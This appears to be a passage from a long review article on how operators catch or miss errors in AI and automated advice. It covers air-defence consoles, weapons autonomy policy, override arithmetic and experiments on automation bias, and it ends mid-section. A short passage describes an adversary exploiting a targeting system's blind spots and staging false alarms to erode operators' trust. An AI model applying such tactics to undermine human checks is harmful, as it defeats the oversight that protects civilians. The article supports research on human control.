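# Training operators to challenge AI advice and keep control in human-machine teams

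## What it means to disagree with a machine

People in many occupations now act on the output of automated systems. Software marks a possible tumour on a scan, proposes a change to a computer program or labels an object on a radar screen as hostile, and a doctor, programmer or soldier decides what to do about it. Hospitals, companies and armies rely on that person to notice and reject the machine's errors, but people often fail to do so. They also reject correct advice, which can do as much damage. Psychologists, engineers, lawyers and military trainers have studied how operators come to make these mistakes, and whether training or rearranging the work makes them rarer.

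A soldier is at an air-defence console when radar detects an aircraft. Software compares its speed, height and course with stored patterns, labels it "hostile" on the screen and recommends firing. The soldier has perhaps ten seconds to notice the label, look for anything that contradicts it (a civilian transponder signal, say, or a climb where an attacker would dive), judge which to believe, and then press a key or leave it alone. Disagreement can fail at any of these steps. A soldier who never looks at the transponder signal has no grounds to disagree, and one theory of why people defer starts from where their attention goes. A soldier who looks and doubts may still run out of time, or lack the authority to hold fire. An observer sees only whether she presses the key, and cannot tell from that which step failed.

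The soldier and the software form a human-machine team, in which people and automated systems share a task and a person usually holds final authority. The word "team" can suggest a closer partnership than this. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes an American military ambition to turn intelligent machines from tools into partners, but judges that most were still tools in 2021. The software on the console is a decision-support system, which recommends an answer or action that a person may accept or reject. An AI agent carries out a sequence of actions itself, such as searching files, writing code and running it, while a person supervises or approves.

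An override is a human decision to reject, change or stop what the machine recommends or does. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). Automation researchers use "operator" more loosely, for anyone who works with a machine's output, including radiologists and office workers.

### Approving and supervising

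An organisation can require a person to approve each action before the machine takes it, usually called "human in the loop", or it can let the machine act while a person supervises and may intervene, usually called "human on the loop". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, matches these roughly to two Pentagon categories, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. Weapons in a third category, autonomous weapon systems, can select and attack targets after activation without further human action.

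Approving and supervising differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If a soldier is distracted, an air-defence battery that needs her approval will not fire, but one she only supervises will. A supervisor also has to override the machine before it acts, whereas an approver can delay firing while she thinks, though a real attacker may get through in the meantime. Requiring approval does not in itself make the battery safe, because if the approver accepts every recommendation, the battery is in effect firing by itself after a short delay.

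The same drone can be run with a human approving each target or only supervising. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that the drone can carry out a whole mission while someone watches. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator must still make the final decision on each target. The operator's job therefore depends on the drone's design settings and operating rules rather than its technical capacity.

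Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that American policy requires a human in the loop. Officials and commentators cite this requirement, but the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons does not contain it. The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and leaves open when that judgement takes place. The department is stricter about some software development. Guidance in force since 8 September 2026, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to the security- or safety-critical functions of the department's software.

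Even when a person genuinely approves an action, circumstances can change before the machine carries it out. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered. It is unclear whether the commander's approval covers hunting the tanks individually, and who is responsible if the swarm then breaks the laws of war. AI agents raise the same problem in ordinary work, since a person who approves a fifty-step plan has not seen the circumstances in which the agent will take the fortieth step. The directive's categories do not clearly cover such agents either. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review the directive within 90 days.

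### The four outcomes

Whatever the human's role, the machine's advice is right or wrong and the human follows it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) counted how often each occurred in an online experiment. The 240 participants had some experience of buying or valuing used cars, but none were professionals. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and an AI model's verdict, and judged whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. Three independent car experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right in 75% of them.

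| Outcome | Researchers' term | At the air-defence console | Share of decisions in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | Correct adherence | The aircraft is hostile and the soldier fires | 54.2% |
| Right advice rejected | Detrimental override | The aircraft is hostile and the soldier holds fire | 20.8% |
| Wrong advice followed | Detrimental adherence | The aircraft is an airliner and the soldier fires | 15.3% |
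| Wrong advice rejected | Corrective override | The aircraft is an airliner and the soldier holds fire | 9.7% |

Most of the field's vocabulary refers to the third row. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can occur without AI, as in the British Post Office case cited in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People accepted the system's figures even though it was unlikely that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

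Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following machine advice that is wrong, as when the soldier fires at the airliner. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a real attacker approaches and the soldier does not look because no label appeared. Omission errors belong in the third row too, because a screen without a warning amounts to advice that no action is needed.

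Complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, is harder to classify. It does no visible harm while the machine is right, so a complacent operator can have a long run of first-row outcomes. Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot driver assistance in 2016. Kahn and colleagues recount that he afterwards praised the system, writing that he had driven past his exits because he was immersed in emails and calls.

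Algorithm aversion, the rejection of machine advice that is right or better than one's own judgement, accounts for part of the second row. Konaev and colleagues warn that too little trust in a capable system leaves it unused and wastes time, while too much trust in a limited one leads to overreliance. Trust in their sense is an attitude of confidence in the system's conclusions and abilities, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, brain recordings or facial expressions, as well as through behaviour. A soldier may distrust her console and still rely on it because she has no time to do anything else.

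A single bad outcome does not prove any of these tendencies. Suppose the console is right 99 times in 100, and the soldier checks the other signals, finds nothing against the label and fires. If this was the hundredth case, she has made a terrible commission error, but she still met the standard of calibrated reliance, which is to rely on a system as much as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants, and no more. Whether someone met that standard depends on what they could have seen at the time.

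### Why more disagreement is the wrong goal

People who follow wrong advice too readily won't necessarily make better decisions if they are taught to push back more, because the result depends on which advice they reject. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and people who follow its advice in two thirds of cases and reject it in the rest. The team gets every case right if people reject only wrong advice, but scores just 33.3% if they reject only correct advice.

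In a task with two possible answers, the team's accuracy follows directly from the table:

team accuracy = machine accuracy + wrong advice rejected − right advice rejected

For the car buyers this gives an accuracy of 75 + 9.7 − 20.8, or 63.9%. A participant who accepted every verdict without looking at a photograph could have expected 75%. The buyers had some ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, since they rejected about 39% of the wrong ones and only about 28% of the right ones. But right verdicts were three times as common, so the buyers still made more than twice as many harmful overrides as useful ones. Overriding would have improved their accuracy only if they had rejected wrong verdicts at more than three times the rate of right ones. With a machine that is right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed nineteen. The more accurate the machine, the better a person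 has to be at telling right advice from wrong to improve on it, and simply instructing people to be more sceptical does not improve that ability.

Telling people to agree with the machine more often doesn't solve the problem either, even where it raises overall accuracy. Some participants saw separate AI verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, next to the overall verdict. This display made them follow right advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but reject wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). Overall accuracy rose by about two percentage points, too little for the experiment to distinguish from chance, while more of the machine's errors got through. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, although shooting down an airliner is far worse than a brief delay. An army that keeps a soldier at the console to prevent that rare mistake would consider this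 result a loss.

The goal is for operators to disagree with the machine when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a similar definition, in which people must both distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that researchers should score responses to right and wrong advice separately, because resistance helps when the advice is wrong and hurts when it is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined questions on which the AI's confidence was low. With one form of assistance, people adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the correct answer in only 28.9% of cases. When more than two answers are possible, people who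 spot the machine's mistake must still work out which of the remaining answers is correct.

The four outcomes also do not show whether advice changed a person's mind, since someone who follows it may have already agreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore has people answer before they see the advice, and infers nothing about reliance when their answer matches the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) likewise looks only at cases where a person's first answer conflicts with the advice. It measures over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people switch to, and under-reliance as the share of right advice that they do not switch to. Mishra and colleagues did not collect a first answer, so their figures for advice "followed" include an unknown number of people who already agreed with it.

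Sometimes the best response is to withhold judgement. The soldier may be able to wait or ask for a second radar reading. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people shown AI advice withheld judgement less often. In one of its studies, with 876 participants, advice that appeared automatically also lowered the share of correct answers, by about 20 percentage points when nothing was at stake and about 13 when something was.

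### Control, autonomy and the evidence

The worry about overrides draws on two broader ideas, meaningful human control and human autonomy. Meaningful human control means that a person understands, can influence and can answer for what the system does. Lawyers and philosophers dispute its exact conditions, and according to Just Security it has no agreed definition. Human autonomy is a person's capacity to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. This definition closely follows Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, who add that researchers have no agreed definition for interactions between people and AI. Human autonomy is different from the "autonomy" of a weapon, which is the machine's ability to act without a person.

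Someone can keep control over a decision and still lose some autonomy. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote with the help of a chatbot. The writers could have deleted any sentence they liked, but both the opinions in the text and their own opinions shifted towards those the chatbot suggested.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether people can learn to do better, and none can replace the others. Theories explain why an operator might defer, but only data can show whether operators do. In an experiment, the researcher knows which advice was wrong and assigns people to conditions at random, so a difference between groups points to a cause. Experiments are less realistic, however, and the car buyers received a fixed fee whatever they answered. Studies of people at work have real stakes, though often no one can say with certainty which advice was wrong. Accident investigators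 reconstruct one failure in great detail but seldom learn how many similar errors other operators caught. Journalists may provide the only account of a system used in a war, often from sources readers cannot check. Legal and philosophical analysis can establish what control ought to require, but not whether a tired soldier achieves it. A training syllabus records what an organisation teaches, which trainees may not retain. Pooling these sources makes it easy to mistake one notorious accident for a measure of how often operators fail, or to treat a result about used cars as a finding about soldiers under fire.

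## Theories of why people defer and when an override helps

One theory of why people miss machine errors starts from the competition between tasks for their attention. A soldier at an air-defence console, for example, usually also has to answer the radio, log contacts and keep track of friendly aircraft. These jobs stop if she neglects them, whereas the software goes on labelling aircraft whether she watches it or not. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey set out the theory in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that joined research on complacency to research on automation bias, which their colleagues had usually treated separately.

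### How attention moves away from checking

In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, how much an operator checks depends on the system, the situation and the person. A soldier has little reason to look for mistakes in a system that is nearly always right, and a heavy workload gives her other things to attend to. People also differ in how readily they leave a machine unwatched. As these factors combine, she shifts her attention from the software's labels to the tasks that only she can do. She can then make both omission and commission errors, because she is no longer looking at the signals that would contradict the software.

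Usually, however, the software makes no mistake. The soldier looks away, nothing bad happens and she has more time for the radio, so she looks away more readily the next time. Each uneventful shift strengthens the habit without testing whether she would have caught an error. Noticing a failure makes her check more again, but with a good system months may pass before she notices one.

Experiments give some support to the workload part of the model. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe one in which people with several tasks were most complacent when the system's reliability was high and constant. When people had no other tasks, the system's reliability did not affect how well they monitored it. In eye-tracking studies, people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process.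 But complacency persisted when two research teams moved the monitoring display to the centre of the screen, so having the information in view is not enough to prevent it.

A result from medicine fits the model less well. The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* used software that warns clinicians about unsafe prescriptions. Participants overlooked errors that the software had not flagged and acted on clinically wrong alerts, but neither more complex tasks nor interruptions made them do so more often, as the researchers had expected they would. The result may differ because an interruption distracts someone only briefly, whereas a second task competes for attention throughout. Still, it counts against any simple rule that busier people defer more.

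The evidence on personal traits is thinner. Merritt and colleagues wrote a questionnaire about attitudes to automation under heavy workload and gave it to 475 online workers. Answers to the items about monitoring correlated moderately (0.42 in absolute value) with how often people said they would check a machine in hypothetical scenarios. The study did not observe actual checking, so an army could not yet use the questionnaire to choose console operators. Experience does not clearly protect against deference. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Later experiments have tested that conclusion.

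A soldier who checks a reliable system less often is not necessarily complacent. If the software is almost always right and she has an important radio call to answer, answering it may be a better use of her time than checking. Calling her complacent requires a standard for how often she should have checked, but researchers have often inferred complacency just from a missed error. Merritt and colleagues object that this is circular, because it defines complacency partly by the outcome that complacency is supposed to explain.

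### The hardest cases and the least practice

Attention explains why operators might not notice an error. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) also considered what happens once they do. The paper dealt mainly with industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Because the plant is usually already behaving abnormally when they take over, operators need more skill than average, but automation has taken away their practice.

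Bainbridge described how operators lose skill when they monitor a plant instead of controlling it. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level in a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. The skill of timing these adjustments fades without use, so a veteran who has spent a long time watching may perform like a beginner when she takes over. She then cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from her own correction. Her knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often.

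She also lacks a picture of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has had no such preparation. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports a similar problem in drivers. In a Macquarie University study, people using automated driving systems overestimated their awareness and readiness, and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually.

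Watching is also difficult because the operator must judge how well a system is doing a job that it was installed to do better than she can. The computer may combine more measurements than she can, and faster, so she cannot retrace its reasoning as it works and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this task impossible, which is too strong for some jobs. The soldier at the console has a basis for disagreeing with the software because she can look at a transponder signal that it did not use. An operator who sees only the inputs that the machine has already weighed, and weighed better than she could, has very little basis for disagreeing.

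Not every operator defers. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual control. She suggested that workers value skill partly because it assures them that they can take over, and that monitoring a machine is boring yet carries great responsibility. She also worried that the first automated plants depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not acquire. Her paper bases its argument on other people's studies and contains no new experiment; later studies of people at work measured how much skill they lose. Her argument implies that the most successful systems may require the most spending on training, because they rarely need a human to intervene.

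### Better machines and rarer errors

If people check a machine less when it has a good record, improving it may lead them to catch a smaller share of its remaining errors. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people detected more failures when a system was less reliable, though still fewer than people doing the task by hand. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health-care quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant over time if an AI model rarely errs, and so miss the few errors it makes.

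Rare errors are hard to notice, even for someone who is trying. If the console presents one aircraft a minute and labels 95% of them correctly, the soldier meets a wrong label every 20 minutes on average. At 99.9% accuracy, she meets one about every 17 hours, or roughly once in two eight-hour shifts. Bainbridge cited 1950 laboratory work on watchkeeping, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making the soldier write something down does not guarantee attention, since people can copy numbers into a log without noticing what they are.

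A good machine can be safer than a poor one even if its operators show more automation bias. For example, if operators catch 70% of errors from a machine that is right 80% of the time, they miss 60 errors in 1,000 cases. If they catch only 20% of errors from a machine that is right 99% of the time, they miss 8. However, failures can have more severe consequences when the system is highly reliable, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*.

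Bainbridge considered adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, but rejected the idea because operators would stop trusting the system. Her objection is to making the machine seem less reliable than it is, so it would be weaker against an exercise in which operators know that someone has planted errors.

### When an override adds value

The subtraction used for the car buyers, wrong advice rejected minus right advice rejected, can be rewritten to show how the machine's accuracy affects the result. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, so that 1 − *a* is the share of cases in which its advice is wrong. Let *c* be the share of wrong advice that the operator corrects, and *f* the share of right advice that she rejects. Per case, she repairs (1 − *a*)*c* errors and spoils *af* right answers. Compared with a machine working alone, the team gains

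net gain in correct decisions per case = (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*

Where there are more than two possible answers, *c* counts only the cases in which she also finds the right one.

If a machine is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, an operator who corrects 60% of its 50 errors fixes 30. If she also wrongly rejects 2% of the 950 right answers, she spoils 19, and the team gets 11 more cases right than the machine would alone. If she rejects 4%, she spoils 38, and the team gets 8 fewer right than the machine would alone, even though she catches just as many errors. The table adds two other machines for comparison.

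| Machine accuracy | Wrong advice corrected (*c*) | Right advice rejected (*f*) | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled | Correct decisions by the team, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 4% | 120 | 32 | 888 |
| 95% | 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 961 |
| 95% | 60% | 4% | 30 | 38 | 942 |
| 99% | 60% | 2% | 6 | 20 | 976 |

Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are correct. When the advice is 95% accurate, an operator who corrects 60% of its errors leaves overall accuracy unchanged if she also rejects about 3.2% of the correct advice. At 99%, that limit falls to about 0.6%. An operator who caught errors well with last year's software can therefore lower accuracy after an upgrade, even if her behaviour stays the same.

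She could try to raise *c* by becoming more suspicious, but that would usually raise *f* as well. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from her readiness to report one of them. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis, applied the theory to people working with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. People with the more reliable aids discriminated better than those with the 60% aid, but fell further short of the best performance their aid made possible. People came closest to the ideal with poor aids only because the best way to use a very poor aid is to ignore it.

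People reject correct advice for reasons that the attention model does not cover. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) discussed both disuse of automation and misuse, their term for overreliance. According to research reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, many people expect machines to be flawless, so a few visible errors lower their trust too much. People also disregard advice when they trust themselves more than the machine, particularly on familiar tasks. In one simulated warehouse task, experimenters told participants that the system was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, although it was 75% reliable for everyone. Participants who heard 60% underestimated its reliability, as did those who heard the correct figure of 75%, while those who heard 90% came closer to the truth.

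The formula compares the team with the machine alone, and a team that does worse than the machine may still do much better than an unaided person. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, a review focused on health care, report that most research finds that clinicians perform better overall with decision support. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an automated aid did worse than the aid would have done alone. Both findings can be true, because a soldier who is right 80% of the time unaided gains a great deal from the 95% machine even if her overrides lower the team's accuracy to 94.2%. With much weaker machines, people may perform worse than with no automation, and Zhang and colleagues put the threshold for this at a reliability of roughly 70 to 75%.

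### Unequal costs

To weigh a wrongful strike differently from a missed target, let *W* be the harm that the operator prevents by correcting wrong advice and *R* the harm that she causes by rejecting right advice:

net benefit per case = (1 − *a*)*cW* − *afR*

Suppose the software labels 1,000 aircraft hostile and 50 of them are airliners. A soldier who corrects 60% of the wrong labels and rejects 4% of the right ones spares 30 airliners and lets 38 attackers through. If shooting down an airliner is ten times as bad as missing an attacker, her overrides do far more good than harm. The harm would outweigh the benefit only if she let through more than 300 attackers, almost a third of the 950 the software labelled correctly.

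The result reverses when the software labels 1,000 aircraft civilian and 50 of them are attackers, because rejecting a label now means firing. If she rejects just 2% of the correct labels, she stops 30 attackers but shoots down 19 airliners. Under the same ten-to-one weighting, the harm far outweighs the benefit, and she would have to reject no more than about 0.3% of the correct labels to break even. An army that accepts this weighting should make it easy to overrule a "hostile" label and difficult to overrule a "civilian" one. Training soldiers only to distrust the console would encourage both kinds of override.

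The weighting is a moral and political choice. A commander defending a city might reasonably reject a ten-to-one weighting, because an attacker that gets through may kill hundreds of people. The formula can show how much the answer depends on that choice.

### Clustered errors, adversaries and time

A machine that is 95% accurate on average can be much less accurate in some cases than in others. Suppose that 40 of its 50 errors fall among 100 aircraft of an unfamiliar type, and the other 10 among 900 familiar ones. On the unfamiliar aircraft the machine is right only 60% of the time, and overriding it improves accuracy if the soldier rejects wrong labels at more than 1.5 times the rate of right ones. On the familiar aircraft, she must reject wrong labels at more than 89 times the rate of right ones. She should therefore overrule the software fairly readily on unfamiliar aircraft and hardly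 ever on familiar ones, which she could not tell from the average alone.

The screen may not show which cases are unfamiliar to the system. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable system can meet an input unlike those it learned from and confidently predict a low risk of cancer, which a busy clinician then does not question. It adds that clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. So *c* may be lowest in the cases where the system is wrong. Bainbridge noticed a similar problem in industry, where an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until it is beyond control. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

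An enemy can also cause the errors deliberately. If he learns that the machine labels aircraft on a certain flight path "civilian", he will send his own along it, and the accuracy that the army measured in peacetime will no longer apply to the cases the soldier faces. He can attack when she is overloaded. He might even provoke a few conspicuous false alarms beforehand so that she starts to reject correct warnings, since visible errors tend to damage trust. Against such an opponent, *a* and *f* are not fixed properties of the machine or the soldier, so past performance is a weak guide to the next engagement.

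The formula also leaves out the time spent checking. If the soldier spends 30 seconds on each of 1,000 cases, she works for more than eight hours to correct 30 errors. She spoils 19 right answers along the way, so each additional correct decision takes about 45 minutes. Useless advice can slow people down too. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, students sorted shapes as quickly as they could, and they were slower with an aid that was right half the time than with no aid. An aid that was right 82% of the time did not significantly change their speed. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study in which computer assistance made a system perform worse overall, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

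## Laboratory experiments on following wrong advice

The attention theory predicts that people with an automated aid will miss problems they would have noticed without one. To test this, researchers need to give two groups the same problems, one with the aid and one without, and make the aid fail at chosen moments. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published such an experiment in 1999.

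### Simulated cockpits

Their 80 students each flew eight short flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended which button to press. The aid worked properly for 88 of the 100 events, failed to announce six and recommended the wrong action for another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right, so anyone who noticed a conflict knew which to believe.

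Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong prompts. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the same experiment, adds that only one student followed none of the wrong prompts and almost a quarter followed all six.

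Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. They got about 11 more of the ordinary events right and about 6 fewer of the 12 on which the aid failed. The aid was therefore worth having if every event matters equally, but not if a mistake on one of those 12 is more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on an ordinary event. That threshold is easily passed if the failures include engine fires. The 3% figure also makes the unaided students look slightly better than they were, because the researchers counted any button press as noticing the event, even if it was the wrong button.

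The students followed the aid even though they guessed, on average, that it announced only about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. The aid did not improve their joystick control, and they found the flights just as hard as the other students did. This fits poorly with the attention theory, which implies that people who stop checking turn their attention to something else. Skitka found that students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. They said this after flying, though, so it may have been an excuse for the errors as much as a cause. In a follow-up experiment, adding a second crew member to share the checking made no difference.

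*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested airline pilots of highly computerised aircraft on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Pilots have far more training than students and more reason to take a cockpit seriously, but making them accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this only by looking back through the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. When describing their decisions afterwards, pilots also tended to remember confirming signals that had never appeared.

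Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine because of the message. In a questionnaire after the flight, they answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. The experiment had no comparison group without the automated message, but another study made that kind of comparison. It found that 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

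Pilots who know the rule may therefore still break it. This is a reason to be cautious about people's own accounts of how they use a machine's advice. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a military-ethics field study, reports such accounts, and none of its participants mentioned blindly following a robot adviser.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Each image came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

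Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. All three groups therefore rejected roughly a fifth of the correct suggestions. The very experienced radiologists corrected much more of the bad advice without rejecting more of the good, which is what a human check depends on, but they still graded more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

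These numbers compare images with right suggestions to images with wrong ones, rather than readings with and without AI, so some of the gap could arise because the images with wrong suggestions were harder to read. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the numbers directly to practice because the experiment used a simulated AI system.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI but only 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. With only 30 such readings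 in each group, the experiment cannot show that experience protects readers completely, and the results from veteran mammogram readers suggest that it doesn't.

### A robot's advice on whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied people who could no longer check the evidence, unlike radiologists, who can look at an image for as long as they like. Participants saw eight images in succession, each for about two thirds of a second, with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, heard whether a robot agreed, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible, and its agreement was random.

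In a laboratory experiment with 135 participants, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases when a robot disagreed with them. In an online experiment with 423 participants, they did so in 67.3% of cases. They almost never changed their minds when the robot agreed. Accuracy in the laboratory fell from 72.1% before participants heard from the robot to 53.8% after it disagreed, and online it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. A robot in the room had no more influence than one projected on a screen. Online participants reversed their identification 67.9% of the time when the robot was a humanoid that talked and gestured, and 65.1% when it was a machine that showed its verdict in a text box.

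Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and note that people might have inferred that something was wrong because the robot disagreed with them half the time. That inference would have been difficult, because the robot disagreed about six times in 12 rounds, and a perfect robot would have disagreed with the average participant three or four times. Participants never learned which answers were right. Their average confidence was only about 55 out of 100, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone in that position can reasonably switch to what seems a competent second opinion, so many of these reversals were defensible by the standard of calibrated reliance.

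The participants were also somewhat selective. They were more likely to keep their answer when they had been confident in it or when it was correct, and more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Worryingly, they changed most of the decisions the machine disputed even though it had no information, because it seemed competent and nothing in the task could show otherwise. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that researchers should repeat the work with soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff.

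### Cognitive surrender and time pressure

The cockpit aid and the robot gave advice unasked, but people usually choose when to consult a chatbot. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people seven short puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask an AI assistant, GPT-4o, about each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short rationale. It hardly matters that GPT-4o is now an old model, because the researchers dictated its answers.

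Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer without evaluating it. The table shows how often participants in their three main experiments followed the assistant, counting only puzzles on which participants consulted it.

| Condition | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers followed | Puzzles solved without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (359 people) | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% |
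| Experiment 2 (485 people), no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| Experiment 3 (450 people), no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% |
| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% |

In the first experiment, people consulted the assistant on only about half of the puzzles, so they followed it on roughly 42% of all the puzzles for which it would have given a wrong answer. Even this figure overstates the assistant's influence, because some of those who followed it would have given the same answer anyway. Unaided participants got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the assistant's wrong answer was the one that people tend to think of themselves.

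Accuracy better shows what the advice changed. People solved 45.8% of puzzles without AI, 31.5% when the assistant was set to be wrong and 71.0% when it was set to be right. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points and right ones raised it by about 25, so an assistant that was wrong half the time still raised the average score to about 51%. It also raised people's confidence by about 12 points, much more than their improvement justified. "Surrender" is a strong word for this evidence because it implies that people stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave infer it from answers that match the AI's, but someone who thought about the puzzle and was persuaded would have given the same answer.

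People with 30 seconds per puzzle solved fewer of them, with or without AI, but they did not follow wrong answers more often. They followed right answers less often, perhaps because some ran out of time, although there was no clear evidence that the limit changed how well they told right answers from wrong. The time limit mainly hurt their ability to replace a wrong answer with the right one. In an analysis of all the experiments together, people with a time limit corrected only 6.2% of the wrong answers they consulted, about 12 percentage points fewer than people without one. In the same analysis, the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it were about three times as high under time pressure, but this estimate is very imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost no change to a tenfold increase.

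So a hurried person may reject wrong advice about as often as an unhurried one and still give a wrong answer. It is uncertain whether this holds for a soldier at an air-defence console, who may have ten seconds rather than thirty and sees the label on her screen whether or not she asks for it.

### Whether participants had a reason to check

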